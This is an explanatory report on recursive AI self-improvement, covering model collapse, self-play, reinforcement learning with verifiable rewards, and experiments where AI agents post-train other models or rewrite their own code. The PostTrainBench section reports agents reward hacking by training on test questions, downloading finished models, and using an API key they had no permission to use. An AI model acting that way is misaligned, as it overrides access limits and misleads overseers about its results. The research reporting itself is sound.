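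The method also uses far more computation per token. Comparing 16 attempts pair by pair takes 120 judgements for each 128-token chunk, and quality fell when Tan and colleagues tried a scheme that used less computation.

Tan and colleagues call the method "self-improving" because the judge could come from the previous round of the same process, but their experiments didn't run such a cycle. The judges had 8 billion and 120 billion parameters, so a much larger model helped train a small one. They argue that this isn't simply distillation, since their small model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on safety and quality. But the 8-billion-parameter judge was a post-trained model, so it should be better than its base at both.

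### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about machine-made data. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare material disappears first, and later the output loses most of its variety and looks little like the original data.

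Rare material disappears because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose a model has learned that a certain fact appears in one document in 10,000, and it writes 10,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If so, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can any later generation. If every model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, the chance that the fact has vanished rises to about 73% after five generations. Real models also make errors, which accumulate over generations too.

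Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a model with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning on real Wikipedia articles cut its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one, and perplexity rose. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, the damage was minor. Collapse was more likely in this experiment than it would be at a company, because nobody filtered the generated text and the generation method favoured the most likely continuations, which probably removed rare material faster.

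The main reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, with showing that replacing data and accumulating it can have very different results. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only estimates an average from a batch of data, then generates a new batch of the same size around its estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds an equal amount of random error, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the new batch in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so it adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total after 100 rounds is

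1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 1.63

times the first round's error, and it never exceeds 1.65 however long the process runs.

However, keeping real data does not always prevent collapse. *Screening Collapse* notes that accumulation prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions, and that biased selection can speed it up. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generative models of the type used for images still drifted when only 10% of each round's data was fresh. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

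Training on model output degrades a model when nothing selects that output, but with selection the model can still improve. Tan and colleagues trained one version of their model on its own continuations with no judge, and it soon wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols. The share of its continuations preferred to the original model's fell to 2%. When a judge chose among 16 of the model's attempts, quality improved. *SynthSentry* (2026) also lists verification among the known remedies, but notes that these remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has reliable labels. A company has that control over text it generates itself, but much less over machine-written pages it collects from the web without knowing their origin.

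*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines several precautions. In each round, the developers generate new questions aimed at the model's weaknesses, have a strong verified labeller answer them, and add the results to all the earlier data. They then fine-tune the original base model instead of the latest version, so errors in the weights don't carry over.

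Researchers also disagree about what should count as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model performs much worse than it would have if trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could improve every round and still count as collapsed. The comparison is of little use to a developer who has run out of natural text and must choose between synthetic data and no new data.

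### Training on a model's own solutions

In post-training, the simplest method is STaR, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own correct solutions to problems with known answers. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) writes the training set for round *t* as

*D*ₜ = {(*x*, *y*) : *y* is one of the model's answers to *x*, and *R*(*x*, *y*) = 1},

where *R* is 1 for a correct answer. The known answers supply the new information.

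On some narrow tasks, models keep improving for many rounds because each round prepares them for slightly harder problems. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports this for the addition of increasingly long numbers. A pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters progressed to longer numbers faster than one with 1 billion, and both were well ahead of a tiny model trained from scratch.

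Self-rewarding models don't need known answers. The same model writes several responses, grades them and trains towards the ones it graded highly, so its skill as a judge can improve along with its responses. The danger is that it learns to write responses that it grades highly but that aren't actually better. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. In a survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can drive such a loop, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided judgement of its own work at the bottom. They find that the strongest evidence of self-improvement comes from methods near the top.

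In a newer method, on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model gets extra information, such as a reference solution. A second copy, the student, attempts the problem without the solution and is trained to match the informed copy's probabilities for each token. This gives much more detailed feedback than marking the answer right or wrong. But Chen and colleagues describe a study in which the training signal was concentrated on style. The informed copy wrote shorter, more direct text, and the student learned the brevity more than the reasoning.

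Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A program marks each of several attempts at a problem 1 or 0, and training adjusts the weights θ to increase the expected reward,

*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* is a problem and *y* is the model's attempt at it. Unlike STaR, RLVR also makes the model less likely to repeat its failures. In GRPO, the most common algorithm, each attempt's score depends on how it compares with the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

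RLVR needs a large supply of problems that a program can check. In *ReSyn* (2026), AI generates both the problems and the programs that check them, which removes some of the human work. Training can be unstable even when the reward accurately measures success. Chen and colleagues cite a study of coding models trained with such a reward, in which accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

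### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, the model also writes the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve programming puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the puzzle is valid and the solution is correct.

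Leaving out the earlier examples that prompt each proposal, the model trains to maximise

*J*(θ) = E[ *r*_propose(τ) + λ · *r*_solve(*y*, *y*\*) ].

Here τ is the proposed puzzle, *y*\* is the correct answer according to Python, and *y* is the model's answer. The solving reward is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. To set the proposing reward, the model tries the puzzle several times. If *s* is the share of successful attempts,

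*r*_propose = 1 − *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 when *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

The proposer therefore gains nothing from puzzles that are trivial or impossible. The reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it is highest for moderate difficulty. By the formula, a puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved four times in eight earns 0.5.

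The training improved coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Although the puzzles were all about code, the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that the training used no human-written problems or answers, but the base models had learned from human text, and people chose the three kinds of puzzle. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, and they call for more work on safety.

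Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter too. They start with two copies of a model. A Challenger earns reward for problems at the edge of what a Solver can do, and the Solver trains on them. The training answer is whatever the Solver says most often over repeated attempts. The *R-Zero* project page gives these scores, where the overall score also covers general reasoning:

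| Stage | 4B model, mathematics | 4B model, overall | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| After problems from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| After round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| After round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| After round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's gain in mathematics and 76% of the larger one's. If the improvement were self-reinforcing, later rounds would have added at least as much as earlier ones.

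Longer runs suggest that the gains can reverse. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the mathematics score under ordinary self-play peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0% by round 7. The accuracy of the majority-vote answers fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5. Majority voting removes random slips, but if the model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, that mistake wins the vote and training reinforces it. Such mistakes are more common on harder problems. Keeping a record of the model's weaknesses and choosing problems to address them delayed the peak to round 5 and raised it to 72.3%, but the score still fell to 71.4% by round 7.

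In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of the model's own labels instead rose over three rounds. The model labels existing questions, with harder ones chosen as it improves, so there is no proposer to drift towards questions that the model answers consistently but wrongly. Three rounds may also be too few to reveal a decline, since ordinary self-play in *Learning What to Practice* was still improving in round 3.

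*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-play to agents that answer questions by searching for documents. *False Frontiers* (2026) found a serious problem with such systems. When the proposer writes a question from a document and gives it a wrong answer, the solver trains on that answer and repeats the error on later questions from the same document. The proposer then earns reward because the two agree, and the training score rises as this false agreement spreads. Having the same model check each answer six more times removed only part of the problem. A method that also addressed the overlap between the solver's training and the questions it later evaluates beat ordinary self-play by more than 8 points.

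*J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver. This could extend self-play to tasks with no automatic check, but it makes the system depend even more on its own judgments. Unlike a code interpreter, a judge trained with the solver can come to make the same mistakes as the solver.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even with a perfect verifier, RLVR can reinforce only what the model has already done at least once. If Pachocki is right that reinforcement learning draws out what the base model could already do, it should make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving a problem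 is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If reinforcement learning raises the chance on one problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single try, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

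Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. At 32 billion parameters, the base model solved about 9% more of one mathematics benchmark than the trained model at *k* = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Song and colleagues had earlier found the same trade-off in models that trained on answers they had checked themselves.

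Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and 24 of the problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. In coding, where a program must pass a set of tests, guessing is even less likely to work. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that comparison used only two problems.

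Distillation, by contrast, improved results at every *k* when a small model was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and compared with its base model. But distillation requires a stronger teacher, which, as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers of the best models don't have. It can therefore pass an existing ability to other models more easily than it can improve on the best ones.

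The main reply is that Yue and colleagues tested too little training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. They limited how far each model could move from a reference version and periodically reset that reference. Their models beat the base models across a wide range of *k* and solved some problems that the base models never solved, however many attempts they had. The gains depended on the length of training and on how well the base model could already do the task. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, so the two studies are compatible.

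*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR fails to extend what a model can solve because of the order of the problems. The model gets no training signal from problems it never solves, which are the ones it would need to learn from to go further. A curriculum can get around this by building up to hard problems through easier ones. The paper claims that the resulting model solves problems it could not solve before this training, given the same large number of attempts. Giving the model equal attempts before and after training is the right test, and the explanation fits how GRPO computes its updates.

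Neither reply proves that the base model lacked an ability entirely. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. This hardly matters in practice, because a developer who turns a one-in-10,000 success into a reliable one has gained something the base model could not deliver without an impractical number of attempts. A high pass@256 is also useful only when something can pick out the correct answer, so on tasks with no easy check, one success in 256 attempts is little better than none.

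Reliability and ability are also hard to separate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 40 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only made each step more reliable would turn a practically impossible task into a feasible one. Yue and colleagues tested self-contained problems and suggest that training on many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce abilities that their experiments did not.

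## AI agents that post-train other models

Outsiders can have AI agents do all of a model's post-training and then see how good the resulting model is. Several companies publish base models, so the agents can skip pretraining, and post-training a small model is affordable. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each describe an experiment from autumn 2026. At rental prices, the first cost about $12,000 and the second about $47,000. The company that made the base model usually also releases its own post-trained version, which shows what a professional team achieved from the same starting point.

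### One model, one benchmark, ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, a benchmark and ten hours on a single H100 chip to raise the model's score on that benchmark. The agent chooses its own data and methods and, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, gets no starter code or human help. The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions, code, software tool calls, health advice and chat. A full test therefore takes 28 runs.

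The total score weights each benchmark by 1/(*t* − *b*), where *b* is the base models' average score and *t* is the average for the versions their makers post-trained. With these weights, the total also gives the average share of the gap that an agent closed:

share of gap closed = (agent's total − base total) / (makers' total − base total).

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with and without a set of tools and written procedures for post-training, also called AutoTrainess. The base models score a total of 7.5, and the versions post-trained by their makers score 51.1. The agents closed between a tenth and half of that gap. Codex and OpenCode are general-purpose harnesses for coding agents.

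| Agent | Score alone | Score with AutoTrainess | Gap closed alone | Gap closed with AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 | 28% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 | 11% | 28% |

These scores probably understate what agents can do now, because GPT-5.4 is several releases old and Yu and colleagues used Nvidia's H20, a slower chip than the H100. The comparison with the makers' own versions is also uneven. According to the *PostTrainBench* leaderboard, training those versions usually took far more computing than ten hours on one chip. But a maker's version has to be good at everything, while an agent can specialise in one benchmark. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on the tool-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

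AutoTrainess gives an agent what human engineers know about running a post-training project. It specifies the training software and requires a short trial before any long run. After each evaluation, the agent must read 15 of the model's answers, decide whether the data, the training or the answer format caused the failures, and log the result. The weaker agent gained about twice as many points from AutoTrainess as GPT-5.4 did. The parts also seem to depend on each other. On one of the base models, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 without AutoTrainess, 32.6 with all of it, and 20.2 when Yu and colleagues removed only the training procedures. Each score covers only seven tasks, so chance may explain some of the difference.

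*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents engaged in reward hacking by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating training data with an API key they had found but had no permission to use. Later experiments therefore blocked the agents' access to the scoring and the keys.

### Ten agents build an assistant

In RSI Arena, ten frontier models each had to build a general assistant by post-training Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, without knowing which benchmarks the assistant would face. No person chose the training data or wrote the training code. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a mixture-of-experts base model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of API credit for its own inference. The first stage lasted six days, although two agents joined about two days late.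 The agents shared 64 chips, so they often had to queue.

Huang and colleagues scored the finished models on 20 benchmarks. They also ran blind comparisons where visitors to a conference and a website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. Both evaluations used Nvidia's own post-trained version as the reference. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its model and had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve it.

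In the table, "gap closed" is the median share of the distance from the base model to Nvidia's version, across the 12 benchmarks where Nvidia's version led by more than 10 points. The ratings come from the votes, adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

| Agent | GPU-hours, stage 1 | Gap closed, stage 1 | Change in stage 2, in points | Rating minus Nvidia's, stage 1 | Rating minus Nvidia's, stage 2 |
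|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | +11 | +1 | +7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | −18 | −92 | −24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | −2 | −70 | −61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | −1 | −56 | −46 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | +3 | −156 | −96 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | +4 | −69 | −83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | +4 | −207 | −35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | +3 | −113 | −68 |
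| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 0 | −112 | −125 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | +1 | −160 | −62 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant. The base model had never learned to use the token that ends an answer, so each agent had to teach its model to stop. All ten fine-tuned their models on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers.

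The 76% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covers results that varied widely by test. The model it trained beat Nvidia's version on a broad knowledge test, 69.0 to 64.3, but closed only about 14% of the gap on problems from a recent mathematics contest. Nvidia's version ran with reasoning turned off, which is the closest match to how most of the agents' models answer but isn't its strongest setting. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, Nvidia's version scored 33% with reasoning off and 75% with it on, while the model Astra trained scored 28%.

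In the blind comparisons, Astra's model and Nvidia's scored about the same after the adjustment for style. Without the adjustment, Nvidia's led by 21 points in the first stage and 93 in the second. The adjustment makes a difference because voters chose the longer answer in 72% of decisive votes. It removes a bias if padding impressed them, but if the longer answers explained more, it removes part of what made them better. When Huang and colleagues paired the two models directly after the second stage, voters preferred the answer from Nvidia's model 39 times out of 65 and the one from Astra's model 18 times, which suggests that Nvidia's model was further ahead than the adjusted scores indicate.

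Using more computation did not reliably produce a better model. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, with 98% of its budget left, when its model got 59 out of 60 on a test that Gemini had written. Voters still rated that model above two whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. But Gemini's test was far too easy, since the model had closed less than half of the gap on the full benchmarks.

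Agents that kept going lost much of their time to ordinary engineering problems. GLM-5.3 spent about seven hours on memory errors, then wrote its own training program, which ran roughly seven times faster than the standard one. Step 5 Preview discovered that two of its supposedly new models were unchanged copies. Training had crashed, but the system had recorded the jobs as finished. The organisers had to step in once, imposing a limit because the agents were reserving so much memory that chips sat idle.

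### Learning from people's votes

For the second stage, each agent received 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, each with both answers and the vote. Eight of the ten models then moved closer to Nvidia's in the ratings. The median gain was 28 points, but three of the eight gained 10 points or less.

The evidence that eight out of ten models improved is weaker than it seems, because all ten gains depend on the rating of one reference model, Nvidia's version. That model joined the first round of voting late, and its rating there has a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. If the estimate of 1,094 was 28 points too high, the median gain would be zero and only five models would have improved. An error of that size would not erase the large gains, especially the 172 points for DeepSeek's model.

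It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the votes, because the agents had three more days of training and no control group spent that time without feedback. MiniMax's model gained 68 points even though MiniMax did not train it on the comparisons. Withholding the votes from some agents could separate the two effects.

Some agents found real faults in the comparisons, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition, and also noticed what voters liked. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training data to encourage longer answers. The median answer from DeepSeek's model, which had been rated lowest, grew from 61 tokens to 508 after the second stage. The style adjustment should remove most of the advantage of length alone, so the new answers were probably better in other ways too. Length also can't explain the 98-point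 gain by Step 5 Preview's model, whose answers stayed about the same length.

The median improvement in benchmark scores was only 2 points of the gap, and changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in the ratings. MiniMax's model lost 18 points of the gap, largely because it stopped ending its answers in the format the scoring programs read. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, up from 80 in the first stage. The missing line might not bother a human reader, but it would cause a program that depended on it to fail.

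### Safety when nobody asks for it

The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and the resulting models varied widely in how safe they were. Huang and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a test that scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer. Nvidia's version scored 1.0 and the base model 16.9. After the first stage, the models that Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark had trained scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. The base model had seldom given useful answers to harmful requests, so teaching it to be helpful without teaching it when to refuse made it more dangerous.

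In the second stage, MiniMax's model went from 2.6 to 24.5 on the same test, while its rating with voters rose. Three other models became safer. MiMo's model kept its low StrongREJECT score but did much worse on a test of social bias, more often naming a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. The agents might not have learned about changes like these from the votes, since few voters test a chatbot with harmful requests.

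Agents may also be able to work on such problems when someone assigns them. Zhou and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, as an example of research that agents have begun to automate. "Well-characterized" is an important condition because it means someone has already found and described how the model misbehaves, whereas nobody had told the agents in RSI Arena what to look for. An agent that had thought to test for harmful answers could have added refusals to its training data.

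### A team that matched the maker's model

In Athanor, the agents worked as a team on a smaller model. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, had 104 hours to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They could use public data and their own models' output but could not call or download any other model. People gave them no research advice.

The agents could request scores on six development tests, covering mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step tasks in a simulated household. The scoring program ran outside their sandbox, so they couldn't alter it. After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues used six matching tests with different questions to check whether the resulting model had merely become good at the development tests. The agents did not know these additional tests existed.

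| Model | Development tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (hybrid) | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched the maker's instruct version on both the development set and the hidden set, with small leads well within the margin of error. Both of the maker's reasoning models did better, and they are arguably the fairer comparison because the agents' model also writes out its reasoning before it answers. The tie with the instruct version also depends on the household tasks, where the agents' model was far ahead after training on recorded solutions to similar tasks. On the other five tests alone, it trails the instruct version by 1.8 points on the development set and 1.2 on the hidden set.

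The agents started with working code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and averaging the weights of several models. Running that code unchanged produced about 40% of the eventual gain on the development tests and 31% on the hidden tests. The agents achieved the rest mainly by choosing data and combining known methods.

The agents' best research came from reading the model's mistakes. On most of the tests, the scoring program made the model always pick its most likely next token, and one agent noticed that this often made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space. Reinforcement learning hadn't fixed the problem because training picked tokens partly at random, which rarely causes such loops. The agent changed the training so that a quarter of the attempts always used the most likely token, and looping answers then earned no reward. After the agent also rebuilt its set of training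 problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The techniques weren't new, but the diagnosis would have been good work for a human engineer. Within six hours, all four agents were using the new training method.

The operator unintentionally changed how the agents worked. For almost 16 hours, the agents read each other's files but shared no models. The operator then told them that only the team's best model would count, a rule their instructions had left out. An agent first copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21, every new record came from combining models that different agents had trained.

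The four agents had largely similar ideas. Within the first hour, all of them chose the same public dataset as their main source, and none ever ran a controlled comparison with another. That dataset made up 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first training mixture. One agent later tried a different line of models, but it scored lower and the team dropped it. The score reached about 60 after $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Four agents built on different models might have tried a wider range of ideas, but nobody has repeated the campaign that way.

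A stronger model wrote the reasoning in that dataset, so the agents were still learning from its published output despite the rule against using other models. The comparison with Alibaba's version remains fair because Alibaba also used its own larger models to help train its small ones.

Zhou and colleagues say that earlier versions of Athanor, which prescribed forms and approvals for each experiment, held stronger agents back more than they helped. AutoTrainess also imposes a lot of procedure, but it raised scores. The two results are consistent if procedure mostly makes up for what an agent doesn't know, since AutoTrainess helped the weaker agent most and Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-5.4. Both systems also take over routine work that agents do badly. In Athanor, the agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, and less than 1% of the available chip time was lost waiting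 for an agent to decide what to do next.

### Training the agent itself

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to train the agent itself, which the experiments above did not do. The goal was an agent that is better at machine-learning engineering, which means writing programs that learn to make predictions from data. The team built 5,758 practice tasks, many of them from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B learned to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine two programs. Each program ran on real data, and its score determined the reward.

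The team tested the agent on contests from MLE-Bench Lite, with 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. With the same search software, the trained agent's medal rate was 60.6%, compared with 39.4% for the original model. Better search software raised the trained agent's rate to 71.2%, higher than that of GPT-5.5 running in Codex. That comparison overstates the trained agent's advantage, because the search software also outperformed general-purpose harnesses when the team paired it with frontier models. On a separate set of research tasks, the trained agent matched the best known result 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the original model.

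The work in *Frontis-MA1* comes closer to recursion than RSI Arena or Athanor, because the agent that makes the improvements has itself improved. But the team designed the training, and what the agent got better at is building small prediction programs. *Frontis-MA1* presents this as a step toward recursive self-improvement.

### Why none of these models is a successor

The models trained in RSI Arena and Athanor are far weaker than the agents that trained them. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent on PostTrainBench and found that it performed poorly. That model is about the same size as the one trained in RSI Arena and almost nine times the size of the one trained in Athanor. Even the best models from RSI Arena and Athanor would therefore probably be much worse at the next round of post-training than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 were at the first.

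A direct test would be to have an agent post-train an open model to do post-training, replace the agent with that model, and check whether the next model is better or worse. Huang and colleagues also call for experiments in which the improved models do the later research. With current open base models, performance would most likely drop at the first step, but the size of the drop would be informative, and researchers could repeat the test as base models improve.

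The agents were also trying to reach a level that people had already reached, and they could use published recipes and data from stronger models. Agents improving a frontier model would have to find out what works without those aids, and each attempt would take far more compute. The Athanor team could fully evaluate 174 versions of its model in about four days only because the model is so small.

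Much of the work would be the same, however. An AI company's engineers also spend their time on memory errors, broken answer formats and faulty data, and the best agents now deal with most of these for days at a time without help. They are less reliable at judging whether the result is good. Gemini stopped based on its result on an easy test, none of the Athanor agents checked whether its main dataset was the best available, and in RSI Arena several agents released models that were less safe than the one they started with.

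## Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in RSI Arena and Athanor improved other models but not themselves. A coding agent can also edit its own harness, which is ordinary code. Several systems have done this since 2025, and their benchmark scores have risen substantially, but whether they have become better at improving themselves is much less clear.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. That function is usually the total reward *r* it expects between now and the end of its life at time *T*:

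*u* = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) ].

The searcher generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves that

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep the present code and go on searching).

The machine then carries out the rewrite. The value of keeping the present code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes this test is also better than waiting. The machine therefore can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

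Some of these proofs would be easy. A rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install is probably worth making. But most useful changes to a modern agent are harder to prove worthwhile. Whether a new search tool helps depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to it on bugs it has not yet seen, and nobody can write axioms that describe that response.

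Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. Schmidhuber's proof searcher tries programs that write proofs, giving less time to longer programs. If there are *K* possible instructions and the right program has length *l*, the search can take about *K*^*l* times as long as running that program. With 10 instructions and a length of 30, that factor is 10³⁰. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit that faster computers can't remove. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to ignore some real improvements.

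### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system, the DGM, started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In outline, it works like this:

```
archive = {first agent and its score}

repeat 80 times:
    parent = choose(archive)
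    child  = parent edits a copy of its own code
    score  = benchmark(child)
    if child can still edit code:
        add child and score to archive
```

Before each edit, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then implements it. A child enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later edit might build on it.

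The chance of choosing an agent as parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the system still picks it about half as often.

On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects, the best agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) solved 50%, up from 20% for the first agent. The best open-source agent built by people solved 51%. The DGM's code changes let its agent view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

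The 50% score probably somewhat overstates the agent's general skill, because the system chose its best agent using tasks that also count towards the final score. Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, gives an idea of how large this effect is. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both.

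SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a good measure of frontier coding. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value after an audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that the tests for many of the hardest tasks rejected correct solutions. Comparing the first and last DGM agents is still informative because both used the same model, but the last agent's 50% score can't be compared with current systems' scores on newer tests.

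Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row, where the first agent made every edit, is the most relevant to recursion. SWE-bench scores still rose 19 points, nearly two thirds of the full system's gain, so at most about a third of that gain came from having improved agents make the later edits. Even that may be an overestimate, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run, and a comparison at equal cost might show a smaller gap.

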